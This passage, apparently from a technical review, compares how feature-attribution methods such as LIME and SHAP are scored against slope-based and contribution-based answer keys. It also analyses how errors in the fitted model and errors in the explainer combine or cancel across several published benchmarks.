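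| Architecture | IMN, linear | LFR-IMN, linear | IMN, nonlinear | LFR-IMN, nonlinear | IMN, piecewise | LFR-IMN, piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabResNet | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.96 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 0.37 | 4.47 | 3.45 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 19.11 | 3.61 |
| NODE | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 3.12 | 2.34 |

The penalty never made the score worse, and on the linear data it prevented what looks like a collapse of the weights toward zero. Without the penalty, an IMN built on a multilayer perceptron scored 0.96 on that data, almost exactly what a list of zeros would score on a network that had learned the function. This matches the near-zero weights in the two-feature example. On the piecewise data, LFR-IMN improved on IMN's score by only 23% with the multilayer perceptron, and its scores with the other three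 architectures were still between 2.3 and 3.6.

A fairer comparison would have every method explain the same network. LIME and SHAP could explain the trained LFR-IMN, and the network's plain gradient could serve as another baseline. If LIME's error on the piecewise data then fell far below 3.20, much of LFR-IMN's lead there would come from having a smoother function to explain.

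## Scoring against contributions instead of slopes

LIME beat SHAP when LFR-IMN's developers scored both against slopes. Other benchmarks score explanations against contributions, and SHAP does much better on most of them. The designers of the two kinds of benchmark disagree about what a local explanation should report.

A single feature is enough to show the difference. Suppose its slope is 10 everywhere, its average is 0.5, and its value at the point being explained is 0.6.

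| Answer key | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 10 | Rise in output per unit rise in the feature |
| Slope times value | 6 | Difference from the output if the feature were zero |
| Shapley value | 1 | Difference from the output if the feature were average |

All three correctly answer different questions, but a benchmark that uses one as its answer key will count the other two as errors. Against a Shapley key, the correct slope has a squared error of 81, while an explanation of zero has a squared error of 1.

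### Additive formulas as the answer key

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, object to Riccardo Guidotti's earlier framework, which used the gradient as its key. They point out that a feature can have a negative slope and still contribute positively to the prediction, as $x_1$ does just past the peak of the tent. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, also reject regression coefficients as a key for LIME and SHAP, because LIME's coefficients apply to standardised features and SHAP reports contributions instead of coefficients.

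Their own key comes from models that add separate terms, each involving one or more features. A term's true contribution at a point is its value there. Before scoring, they convert each explainer's output to the same units. They divide LIME's coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply it by the feature's value. They add the average of the true contribution to the Shapley value. For the feature in the table, LIME's slope of 10 becomes 6, and SHAP's value of 1 becomes 1 + 5 = 6, so both match the key.

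A term such as $x_2x_3$ has no correct division between its two features under this key. Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects procedure handles such terms by comparing totals:

1. List the model's terms and the explainer's contributions.
2. Link a term to a contribution if they have a feature in common.
3. Put everything that is connected, directly or through other links, into one group.
4. In each group, compare the sum of the model's terms with the sum of the explainer's contributions.

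For $3x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_3^2$ at the point (1, 1, 1), the first term forms a group with the contribution of $x_1$, with a true total of 3. The other two terms form a group with the contributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$, with a true total of 2. Contributions of (3, 1, 1) and (3, 50, −48) both get a perfect score because both match these totals. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise that large groups make the test too easy, so they also report how closely the features in the terms and contributions overlap. This overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0.83 in the example.

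They tested five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were irrelevant. The features were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and interactions involved two or three features. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, SHAPR (which estimates conditional Shapley values) and partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value).

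SHAP came closest to the true contributions, both by Euclidean distance and by cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the contributions. All the explainers got worse with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. The ranking of LIME and MAPLE relative to each other depended on the distance measure.

Each explainer's average covers a different set of formulas, because the explainers often failed to return an answer. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. The larger formulas that LIME explained were simpler ones, which is the only reason it seemed to improve with more features.

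### Why SHAP has an advantage under this key

Exact marginal Shapley values would get a perfect score on all of these formulas. MatchEffects produces groups that share no features, so the model is a sum of one function $G$ per group. The Shapley values within a group add up to $G(x) - E[G]$, however strongly its features interact. The conversion adds $E[G]$ back, which gives $G(x)$, the total in the key.

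SHAP's errors must therefore come from how the software estimates Shapley values. With many features, KernelSHAP can evaluate only a sample of the possible groups of present features. The sample is enough for a function without interactions, but interactions introduce sampling error. This fits the finding that SHAP got worse with more features and more interactions.

Carmichael and Scheirer report a result that is harder to explain: for the formula $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1x_4) + x_4/x_1$, SHAP's total moves further from the truth as one feature approaches zero. MatchEffects puts all four terms in one group, and KernelSHAP forces its contributions to add up to the prediction minus the average. The total could therefore be off by a constant if the two averages differed, but the gap should not grow. The cause may be a numerical problem or a mistake in the calculation.

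LIME has the opposite problem. Even perfect slopes are scored as wrong under this key if the function is curved, because slope times value is not the same as the height of the curve. For a term $x^p$, the slope times the value is $px^p$, so the squared error, divided by the squared error of a list of zeros, is $(p-1)^2$. This is 0% for a linear term, 100% for a square and 400% for a cube. For $e^x$ between −1 and 1, it is 39%. Squares, cubes and exponentials were among the most common operations in the random formulas.

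Partial dependence probably did worse than it should have, because Carmichael and Scheirer used the height of each feature's curve as its contribution, and that height also includes the average of all the other terms. Subtracting this average would make the result exact for any function without interactions.

They repeated the test on additive models trained on four real datasets. SHAP's cosine distance from the key was at most 0.049, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. They were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, with distances of 0.111 and 0.209 on the Boston housing data, compared with 0.001 for SHAP. But SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, which give a feature credit for the information it carries about correlated features. The model's terms don't include that credit, so even exact conditional Shapley values would differ from the key.

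Carmichael and Scheirer say that their framework can expose a poor explainer but cannot prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. For Shapley methods, it mainly tests whether the software calculates the values correctly.

### The terms of a logistic regression

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, take their key from two simple classifiers, which they trained on 20 datasets. A logistic regression's predicted probability is not a sum of terms, but the logarithm of its odds is:

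$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = w_0 + \sum_j w_jx_j$$

They use $w_jx_j$ as the true importance of feature $j$ and have the explainers explain the log odds as well. The other classifier, naive Bayes, treats the features as independent within each class. Its log odds also split into one term per feature, which compares how likely the feature's value is in each class.

A small example shows why they don't use the weights themselves. They train a logistic regression on two yes-or-no features and get a weight of 0.422 for each. At the point (1, 0), their key gives 0.422 to the first feature and 0 to the second, although the two have equal weights. If each feature averages 0.5, the Shapley values would be 0.211 and −0.211, so both features matter equally, in opposite directions.

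Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with local permutation importance, which is the average change in the log odds when values from other rows replace a feature's own value. They measured agreement with the key by Euclidean similarity, cosine similarity and Spearman rank correlation. They prefer rank correlation, for the same reasons Akhavan Rahnama later gave in 2023.

Permutation importance was the most accurate method by rank correlation, and LIME was the most accurate by the other two measures. The rank correlations of LIME and SHAP varied widely between datasets and were sometimes negative. How the researchers rescaled the data before training had a large effect, especially for logistic regression.

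Rescaling a feature can change the key. If the feature with a slope of 10 keeps its scale from 0 to 1, its slope times its value is 6. If the researchers standardise it, zero becomes the average and the product becomes 1, the same as the Shapley value. The predictions and the Shapley explanation could be identical in both cases, but the explanation's score would change.

For naive Bayes, standardising the features does not make the key match the exact Shapley values. Suppose 80% of the rows belong to a class where a feature averages 1, and the rest to a class where it averages −1, with a variance of 1 in both. The feature's term in the log odds is $2x$, which averages 1.2 over the data. The exact Shapley value is therefore 1.2 lower than the key at every point, whatever the feature's scale.

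Permutation importance is also closely related to SHAP. When a model is a sum of separate terms, replacing a feature's value with values from all the other rows changes the output, on average, by the term's average minus its current value, which is the Shapley value with the sign reversed. Permutation importance and exact Shapley values must therefore agree when features are ranked by absolute size, so the gap between them in this study came from the calculation. A possible cause is KernelSHAP's default penalty, which sets some contributions to zero. Carmichael and Scheirer switched it off because it would have removed far too many features.

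LIME did better than SHAP by Euclidean and cosine similarity, so scoring against contributions does not guarantee that SHAP will score best. With its default bins, LIME returns a coarse contribution instead of a slope, which may have helped it here.

### A Shapley key for Shapley values

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, avoid the mismatch by comparing Shapley values only with true Shapley values. They introduce RuleSHAP, a Bayesian regression that combines linear terms with yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, and test it on a standard formula:

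$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \varepsilon$$

All features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The noise makes up about 80% of the variance of the output. The true Shapley value of $x_4$ is $10(x_4 - 0.5)$, and the score is the average squared distance from it, divided by the average square of the true values:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(\phi_4(x^{(i)}) - 10(x_4^{(i)} - 0.5)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(10(x_4^{(i)} - 0.5)\bigr)^2}$$

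This score has the same form as the normalised slope error, and a list of zeros scores 100%. The two scores agree for a linear feature. If a fitted model flattens the slope of $x_4$ from 10 to 6, the reported slope and the Shapley value are both 40% too small, and the error is 16% whether it is measured against the true slopes or the true contributions.

Spadaccini and colleagues used the score to compare fitted models, explaining each with Shapley values. They used 100 to 5,000 rows and either 10 or 30 features. With few rows, RuleSHAP was the best at recovering linear effects and identifying irrelevant features, but it missed the curved effect of $x_3$. Random forests recovered the effects poorly even with many rows. This is consistent with Shimizu and colleagues' benchmark, where flattened slopes probably caused much of the error.

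### Slope times input, with mostly irrelevant features

Katakam uses three classification tasks, each with 20 features and three classes. Each class has a score calculated from a few of the features, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise. Fifteen features are irrelevant in the linear and sparse nonlinear tasks, and 14 in the interaction task. To get the answer key, Katakam multiplies the slope of the class's score for each feature by the feature's value (measured from its average in the linear task), then converts the products to positive shares that add up to 1.

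Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, starts from the gradient of a trained neural network. It filters out directions in which the gradient is usually small across the training data, then multiplies each feature's filtered gradient by the feature's distance from its average. The next table shows the average rank correlation with the key. The values in the column for the highest possible score are calculated by assuming that the key covers only the features in one class's formula.

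| Task | Highest possible | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Interaction | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The highest possible score is below 1 because the irrelevant features all tie at zero in the key, while an explainer usually gives each of them a slightly different number. It is given as a range because the three classes' formulas use different numbers of features. On the sparse task, AGOP-IxG's 0.52 is close to the limit, although it looks mediocre.

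These correlations don't help much in deciding whether to score against slopes or contributions. In the linear task, an explainer that ranks the five relevant features above all the others, but in random order among themselves, scores 0.74 on average, and putting those five in the right order raises the score only to 0.76. The test mostly measures how well a method separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. LIME did this badly on the nonlinear tasks, where it gave irrelevant features 62% and 63% of the total, compared with 24% and 40% for AGOP-IxG.

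Multiplying the network's plain gradient by the input uses the same formula as the key, but it gave correlations of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.43, lower than SHAP's on every task. The key uses slopes of the true function, so errors in the network's slopes count against the explanation. Some of these errors are unavoidable. Adding the same function to all three class scores would change the key without changing any label, so no classifier could learn the key from the labels alone.

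### Importance by intervention

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in the fitted model's output when they intervene on that feature:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } j \text{ changed})$$

For tables, they divide each feature's range from 0 to 1 into 100 steps and lower the feature by one step. The feature with a slope of 10 then has an importance of 0.1, or 10 times 0.01. This is in effect a slope key, although the formula looks like one for contributions. For images of birds, they remove a whole part, such as the beak or the wings, so the same formula gives a contribution. Guidotti, whose gradient key Carmichael and Scheirer had criticised, is a co-author.

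They use small steps in tables because no one has to choose a baseline and the changed row is still a valid input that the model could have seen in training.

The tabular test uses a neural network with three inputs. It learns to output 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.875, well above the threshold. Lowering any feature by one step leaves the output at 1, so for a model that has learned the rule perfectly, all three importances are zero. Shapley values with a baseline of zero, the baseline in this test, are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They correctly divide the rise from 0 to 1 among the features, but none of that rise happens within one step of the point. A method that estimates Shapley values perfectly would therefore fail at this point.

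### Rebuilding the model's predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, score explanations without a list of true contributions. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they sort the explained rows into up to 20 bins by a feature's value and average that feature's Shapley values in each bin, which gives one curve per feature. They predict a new row by adding up the curves' values for that row. The score is the share of variance in the model's predictions ($R^2$) that these reconstructed predictions explain on unseen data.

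Selbæk and Hammer tested partial dependence, SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects, a method that adds up small changes in output along a feature's range. They used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four types of model. SHAP did best on the real datasets, where features depend on each other, but came slightly behind partial dependence when features were independent. They prove that, with independent features, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible approximation without interactions.

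LIME again needs a conversion. Selbæk and Hammer say that a LIME coefficient is "a slope and not a contribution", and they multiply it by the feature's distance from its average. This conversion is exact for a linear function but not for a curve. For $x^2$, with $x$ averaging zero, the slope is $2x$ and the converted contribution is $2x^2$. The resulting curve is twice as tall as the true one, so even perfect slopes get an $R^2$ of 0, the same as predicting the average every time.

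Accumulating the slopes along the feature's range would be a fairer way to convert them to contributions. For example, adding up the slope $2x$ in small steps recovers $x^2$ up to a constant, which the method removes anyway. This is the reverse of fitting local lines to Shapley values to recover slopes, and both require a function without interactions.

Selbæk and Hammer also score LIME without converting its coefficients, by averaging the predictions of the local linear models nearest to a new row. They warn against doing the same with SHAP. The Shapley values at each point add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction, so averaging these sums only averages the predictions at nearby points. Made-up contributions with the same sums would score just as well. MatchEffects has the same weakness when all the features fall into one group.

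### The case for each key

The argument for a contribution key is based on what these methods are supposed to do. Lundberg and Lee define a class of explanations, which includes LIME, whose effects add up approximately to the model's output, and Carmichael and Scheirer evaluate the methods by that standard.

But Lundberg and Lee's definition applies to linear models whose inputs are ones and zeros, as they are when LIME bins the features. Carmichael and Scheirer switched the bins off, as did Selbæk and Hammer. Without bins, LIME's coefficients describe slopes, so scoring them as contributions tests the conversion from slopes to contributions as well as the explainer.

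For the loan applicant, a contribution key is suited to explaining why the predicted risk is high, and a slope key to explaining how to lower it. A contribution key also depends on the baseline chosen for comparison, such as zero or the average, whereas a slope key needs no baseline.

The choice of key therefore largely determines which method wins. SHAP led under Carmichael and Scheirer's contribution key and in Selbæk and Hammer's prediction test on real data, while LIME beat SHAP under the slope-based score in the LFR-IMN tests. The exceptions are Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' results by distance and Katakam's linear task, where LIME beat SHAP under contribution keys. In both, the true function or the model's log odds had a simple additive form, which makes slopes and contributions less likely to rank the features differently.

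## A simulated furnace and other fitted models

Most benchmarks take the correct answers from the true function but apply the explanation method to a fitted model, so some of the error in the score comes from the model.

Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, studied this with a chemical simulation of an electric arc furnace, which melts steel with an electric current. The simulator has six adjustable inputs, including arc power and the carbon injection rate, and outputs the share of carbon in the finished steel. Kantz and colleagues rewrote the simulator so that software could differentiate the output with respect to every input. About a week of simulation gave them roughly 10,000 batches with known slopes. They also used a small formula with squares, a product and linear terms in two features, both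 spread evenly between −5 and 5.

Kantz and colleagues trained three kinds of model: a linear regression, an ensemble of four small neural networks, and LightGBM, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees. Before training, they added random noise to the features, with a spread of $l$ times each feature's range, and increased $l$ from zero. They then applied the explanation methods to predictions for clean rows that the model had not seen. They repeated this 50 times with different rows held out.

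At least for slope-based methods, more accurate models gave more accurate explanations. Noise lowered the models' accuracy and, with it, the scores of plain gradients, gradients averaged over the ten nearest rows, and a local version of accumulated local effects. On the small formula, linear regression missed most of the curvature and its slopes scored badly, while LightGBM and the neural networks did well at low noise.

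On the furnace data with LightGBM, the scores of all the slope-based methods unexpectedly rose when Kantz and colleagues added a little noise. They suggest that the noise made the model smoother and its average slopes more accurate. LIME and SHAP scored poorly on both datasets, even without noise.

### What the furnace score can detect

Kantz and colleagues did not use the slope error. Their score takes four steps:

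1. Multiply each number in the explanation by the feature's value.
2. Rescale the results for each point so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
3. Do the same with the true slopes.
4. Subtract the mean squared difference between the two lists from 1.

With two features, step 2 always produces one 0 and one 1. The score for a point is 1 if the explanation puts the two features in the right order and 0 if it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. Kantz and colleagues measured a random baseline of about 0.55 on the two-feature formula. Guessing scores higher with more features. If the rescaled values of six features were evenly spaced, a random order would score 0.77 on average, so 0.55 is too low a baseline for the furnace.

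The first step is wrong for SHAP, because a Shapley value is already a contribution and does not need to be multiplied by the feature's value. For a linear function of features that average zero, the exact Shapley value is $w_jx_j$, and the multiplication turns it into $w_jx_j^2$. Reversing the signs of both features reverses the true order of $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ but leaves the order of $w_1x_1^2$ and $w_2x_2^2$ unchanged. Exact Shapley values therefore give the right order at only one of the two points in each such pair, and score exactly 0.5. The same argument gives 0.5 for a sum of squares. If all the coefficients in the two-feature formula were equal, exact Shapley values would score about 0.56, no better than the measured random baseline.

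LIME ran with its default settings, which group feature values into bins, so its coefficients were also contributions and the multiplication distorts them in the same way. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours slope-based methods. The poor results of LIME and SHAP are weak evidence against either method, and the comparison among the slope-based methods is more informative.

The score also cannot detect flattened slopes, a likely result of noisy inputs. Suppose the true function is linear, the feature is spread evenly over its range, and the noise has a standard deviation of $l$ times that range. A linear regression then learns only a fraction of the slope, even with unlimited data:

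$$\frac{\text{variance of the feature}}{\text{variance of the feature} + \text{variance of the noise}} = \frac{1}{1 + 12l^2}$$

This is 89% at $l = 0.1$ and 25% at $l = 0.5$. If all slopes shrink by the same factor, step 2 removes the factor and the score stays at 1, even though the normalised slope error at $l = 0.5$ would be 56%.

### How two errors can cancel

A reported slope differs from the true slope by the explainer's error $e$ plus the model's error $m$, so its squared error is $e^2 + m^2 + 2em$. The last term is negative when the two errors have opposite signs. In the next table, the true slope is always 10.

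| Case | Model slope | Reported slope | Explainer's error | Model's error | Squared total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation, poor model | 6 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| Unfaithful explanation, poor model | 6 | 9 | 3 | −4 | 1 |
| Unfaithful explanation, perfect model | 10 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

An explainer that overstates every slope by 3 gets the best score when it explains the poor model. It scores better there than it does on the perfect model, and better than an explainer that makes no error does on the poor model.

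Cancellation can have a systematic cause. When a model fits some of the noise in its training data, its slopes fluctuate around the true ones. An explainer that averages over a neighbourhood smooths out these fluctuations, so its slopes can be closer to the true slopes than the model's own, even though it describes the model less faithfully at each point.

### The slope of a random forest

A random forest is the extreme case, because its output changes in jumps and its slope is zero everywhere else. If the true slope is 5, a perfectly faithful explanation gives a slope of 0 and has a squared error of 25. A LIME-style line with a slope of 4.6 has a squared error of only 0.16, because the explainer's error of 4.6 relative to the model nearly cancels the model's error of −5 relative to the true slope.

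To get a useful slope from a forest, we have to measure the change in its output over a finite step. For a step of total width $w$ centred on the point, the slope is

$$\frac{f(x_j + w/2) - f(x_j - w/2)}{w}$$

with all other features fixed. The width matters a great deal. Suppose the true function is $10x$ and the forest approximates it with a staircase that jumps by 1 at every multiple of 0.1.

| Width of the step | Slopes obtained | Normalised slope error |
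|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 at 99% of points, 1,000 at the rest | 9,900% |
| 0.02 | 0 at 80% of points, 50 at the rest | 400% |
| 0.1 | 10 everywhere | 0% |
| 0.15 | 6.7 at half of the points, 13.3 at the other half | 11% |

Tiny steps give slope estimates on a forest that are far worse than reporting zero, although they are the standard way to approximate the slope of a smooth formula. Real forests have many small jumps at irregular places. If the jumps are equal in size and randomly placed, the normalised error is about 1 divided by the average number of jumps within the step, so a step that averages 20 jumps has an error of about 5%.

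A step that is too wide averages over curvature, as LIME does. For the sine in the six-dataset benchmark, a step of width 0.1 recovers 98% of the true slope, and a step of width 0.5 recovers 64%. A step of width 1 spans a full cycle, so it gives a slope of zero.

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, go further and recommend abandoning derivatives for nonlinear models. They prefer to report the change in the prediction when a feature rises by a stated amount, without dividing by that amount. This suits tree models and answers questions such as how much the predicted risk would fall if an applicant paid off $1,000 of debt. But a single change does not show the function's shape between the start and end of the step, so they add a measure of how far the function departs from a straight line over that step. They also warn that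 a large step can end in a region with little training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's output for a single row as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed. The slope of the curve at the row's actual value is the model's local slope in that feature. A forest's curve is a staircase, so we must either smooth it or measure the slope over a finite step. The curve contains the outputs needed for a step of any width. Scholbeck and colleagues describe an earlier method that smooths the curve before taking its slope.

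Shimizu and colleagues derived the answer key for their five real datasets from the slopes of ICE curves. They do not give a step width or a smoothing method, and either could change the key considerably. Scoring against this key measures only the explainer's error, while scoring against their synthetic key also includes the forest's error.

Using both keys on the synthetic data would separate the two errors. For instance, on the datasets where every feature has a true slope of 1 or −1, average ICE slopes well below 1 in absolute value would confirm that the forest had flattened the true slopes.

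### Business researchers who read effects from explanations

The model's error matters most when people use an explanation to learn about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. Another 15% used ambiguous wording. SHAP appeared in 91% of the papers and LIME in 14%.

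To test whether such conclusions are reliable, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features. A linear formula gave each applicant a score, and a threshold on that score decided whether the loan was approved. They trained a neural network on the decisions, then compared explanations for 100 applicants with the true effects using the share of correct signs, the rank correlation, and the overlap among the most important features. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and ranks. LIME did better, but Ragodos and colleagues still considered its results unsatisfactory.

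One applicant's explanation shows both kinds of error. He is married and has no late payments. SHAP gave his late payments the largest positive value. That sign is correct for a contribution, even though late payments reduce the chance of approval. The average applicant has 12 late payments, so having none puts him 1.73 standard deviations below average, and multiplying by the coefficient of −0.75 gives a contribution of +1.3 to his score. SHAP also gave being married a negative value. The formula gives marriage a small positive coefficient, so the exact Shapley value for the true function would be positive, and the error must come from the network or the sampling.

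Ragodos and colleagues repeated the test on 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 independent features, linear formulas and no noise in the labels. The models' accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally got slightly under half of the signs right, and LIME got close to half right.

SHAP's result is almost exactly what correct Shapley values would produce, since for linear functions like these, a Shapley value has the opposite sign to the slope half of the time. The coefficients were random integers between −10 and 10. If all 21 integers were equally likely, about 5% of the features had a coefficient of zero and were irrelevant. The test counted these as correct only if their importance was below 1% of the largest, and a fitted model seldom leaves them that close to zero. If it never did, the expected result would be 48%.

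LIME's result is harder to explain. Ragodos and colleagues turned off its binning, so its coefficients should have the same signs as the slopes. The models can't have been bad enough to account for the errors, because a linear classifier with 82% accuracy on such data would have the signs of at least roughly 80% of its own coefficients right. One possible cause is that LIME can limit the number of features in an explanation. The rest then get zero, which the test counts as the wrong sign for any relevant feature. If LIME kept 10 out of 50 relevant features, at most 20% of the signs could be right.

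### What improved the agreement

On the loan data, several changes made the explanations agree better with the true effects.

| Change | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each value by the feature's distance from its average | Average rank correlation rose from about 0 to about 0.6 | Does not apply |
| Use a more accurate network (AUROC from 0.60 to 0.99) | Better | Better |
| Make the features independent | Better overall | Better overall |
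| Use 2 hidden units instead of 100, at similar accuracy | Better signs and top features | Better ranks |
| Raise the bandwidth from 2.37 and the samples from 1,000, both to 10,000 | Does not apply | Better signs and ranks |
| Average over 100 runs | Not tested | Better |
| Average over ten networks | No significant change | Better signs and ranks |

Ragodos and colleagues divided SHAP values by the distance from the average in all the other comparisons, because the undivided values were no better than random. Neither method recovered all the signs, even with an AUROC of 0.99. Many different models can make nearly the same predictions, so a good prediction score does not determine which one training will produce.

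Some of these improvements depend on the true function being linear. With a bandwidth of 10,000, every sample has practically the same weight, so LIME returns one overall trend. If it also draws its samples around the average of the training data, as it does by default, every applicant gets the same explanation apart from sampling noise. That is ideal when the true slopes are the same for everyone, but on the benchmark's sine data it would be worse than reporting zero.

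Part of the benefit of independent features also comes from how the true effects are defined. Ragodos and colleagues define the true effect of a feature to include its influence through other features. In the original loan data, each late payment lowers the credit score by 4 points, and a lower credit score reduces the chance of approval, so the total effect of late payments is larger than their own coefficient. A slope that holds the credit score fixed leaves out this indirect effect, even if both the explainer and the model are perfect. When the features are independent, there is no indirect effect, so the slope and the total effect are the same.

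Averaging over several networks reduces errors that differ between them, but it cannot remove an error they share, such as slopes that are all too flat. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses about data and then test those hypotheses by other means.

### The blame problem

When an explanation scores poorly, it is hard to tell whether the explainer or the model caused the result. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the "blame problem". It affects synthetic answer keys because the trained model may not have learned the formula behind the data.

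Tests that don't use known true slopes can also give an explanation a lower score because of a fault in the model. One common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. In an example with a photograph of a bird, LIME gives high importance to the bird's body, but the model still predicts a bird after the body is removed. This result lowers LIME's score, although the model may be responding badly to an unnatural image.

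Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the correct answers from the model being explained, as in the tests on logistic regression, so that the model's error does not affect the score. The disadvantage, which Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges, is that an explanation method that succeeds on a simple model may fail on a complicated one.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of small neural networks by hand, instead of training them, so that each network computes a chosen function exactly. Errors in an explanation therefore cannot come from the model. LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so testing them on such a network is equivalent to querying the formula itself, as in the tests with switching and absolute-value functions. Handcrafted networks are more useful for testing methods that also use a model's internal calculations.

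Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored both kinds against the same key, which consists of contributions, usually measured from a baseline of zero. The next table shows some of the mean squared errors.

| Test | Explanation method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | LIME, without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Interacting features | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
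| Features that cancel others | Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Features that cancel others | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Logical "or" | Gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

Errors are usually larger on the trained networks, as we would expect if the model's error adds to the explainer's. But in the last two rows the error is much smaller on the trained network, even though that network is less accurate. For features that cancel others, the choice of network also changes the ranking of the methods. Sampled Shapley values have less than a third of the error of Integrated Gradients on the handcrafted network, but the two methods have about the same error on the trained one.

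Lee and colleagues suggest a reason for the result on cancelling features. Their handcrafted network switches off a hidden unit when one feature cancels another, so the gradient there is zero and gradient-based methods assign no importance to either feature. A trained network probably spreads this behaviour over many units, some of which stay active. The handcrafted result therefore depends partly on how the function was built, and a network with the same outputs but different internal units might give a different score.

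The handcrafted networks also exposed an error in widely used software for DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity of a network's units with their activity at a baseline. DeepLIFT should give no credit to features that do not affect the predicted class. On a handcrafted classifier, its average error was 62.9, which Lee and colleagues traced to how the software normalised the results. After they corrected the normalisation, the error was zero. On the trained network, the uncorrected software had an error of only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would have missed the fault.

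### Running every test twice

Testing an explainer on the true function shows how it behaves when the model is perfect, but people use explainers on fitted models, which have jumps, flattened slopes and false patterns. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, therefore ran every synthetic test first on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy samples from it. The models were a random forest, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and a neural network.

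Oh's tests concern interactions instead of slopes. The method, localised case-based feature importance (CBFI), measures how much the effect of one feature changes when another feature takes values from other rows. If the two features don't interact, the effect doesn't change. Oh compared CBFI with k-SII, an established method that extends Shapley values to pairs of features. Each function had eight features, and the methods ranked all pairs by the strength of their interaction. If $k$ pairs truly interact, the precision is the share of the top $k$ ranked pairs that do.

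| Model explained | Precision, CBFI | Precision, k-SII | Largest CBFI value for a pair with no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.050 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.046 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | 0.044 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the model's output. False interactions appeared only on the fitted models, including when the true function was a plain weighted sum with no interactions. A decision tree can create one by splitting on $x_2$ only among rows with a high $x_1$, which makes the effect of $x_2$ depend on $x_1$ even though it doesn't in the true function. An explainer that reports this interaction describes the tree correctly.

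Comparing the methods required testing them on both the true function and the fitted models. CBFI and k-SII were almost tied on the true function, but k-SII was better on the fitted models, mainly for functions with several interactions, where Oh attributes the gap to sampling noise in CBFI. Results for an older measure, Friedman's H-statistic, which gives one value per pair for the whole dataset, differed even more between the two levels. It ranked the true pairs first on the true function and on the random forest, but its precision was only 0.54 on XGBoost and 0.15 on the neural network.

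Oh's method also labels how each feature acts, for example whether another feature amplifies its effect or switches it off. The labels on the fitted models matched those on the true function in 95% of cases. When Oh instead labelled each comparison with another row separately and took the majority, agreement was only 42% to 52%, because small jumps in the fitted models made features appear to interact. Averaging the effects before labelling them removed most of this error, much as a wider step does when estimating the slope of a forest.

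The same design would work for slopes if the experimenter also compared the model's own slopes with the true ones, using a finite step for tree-based models. The difference between an explainer's scores at the two levels does not measure the model's error, because the explainer's error and the model's error can cancel. The explainer that overstated every slope by 3 had a squared error of 9 on the perfect model and 1 on the poor one, so the poor model would appear to have reduced the error by 8. Comparing its slopes directly with the true ones gives a squared error of 16.
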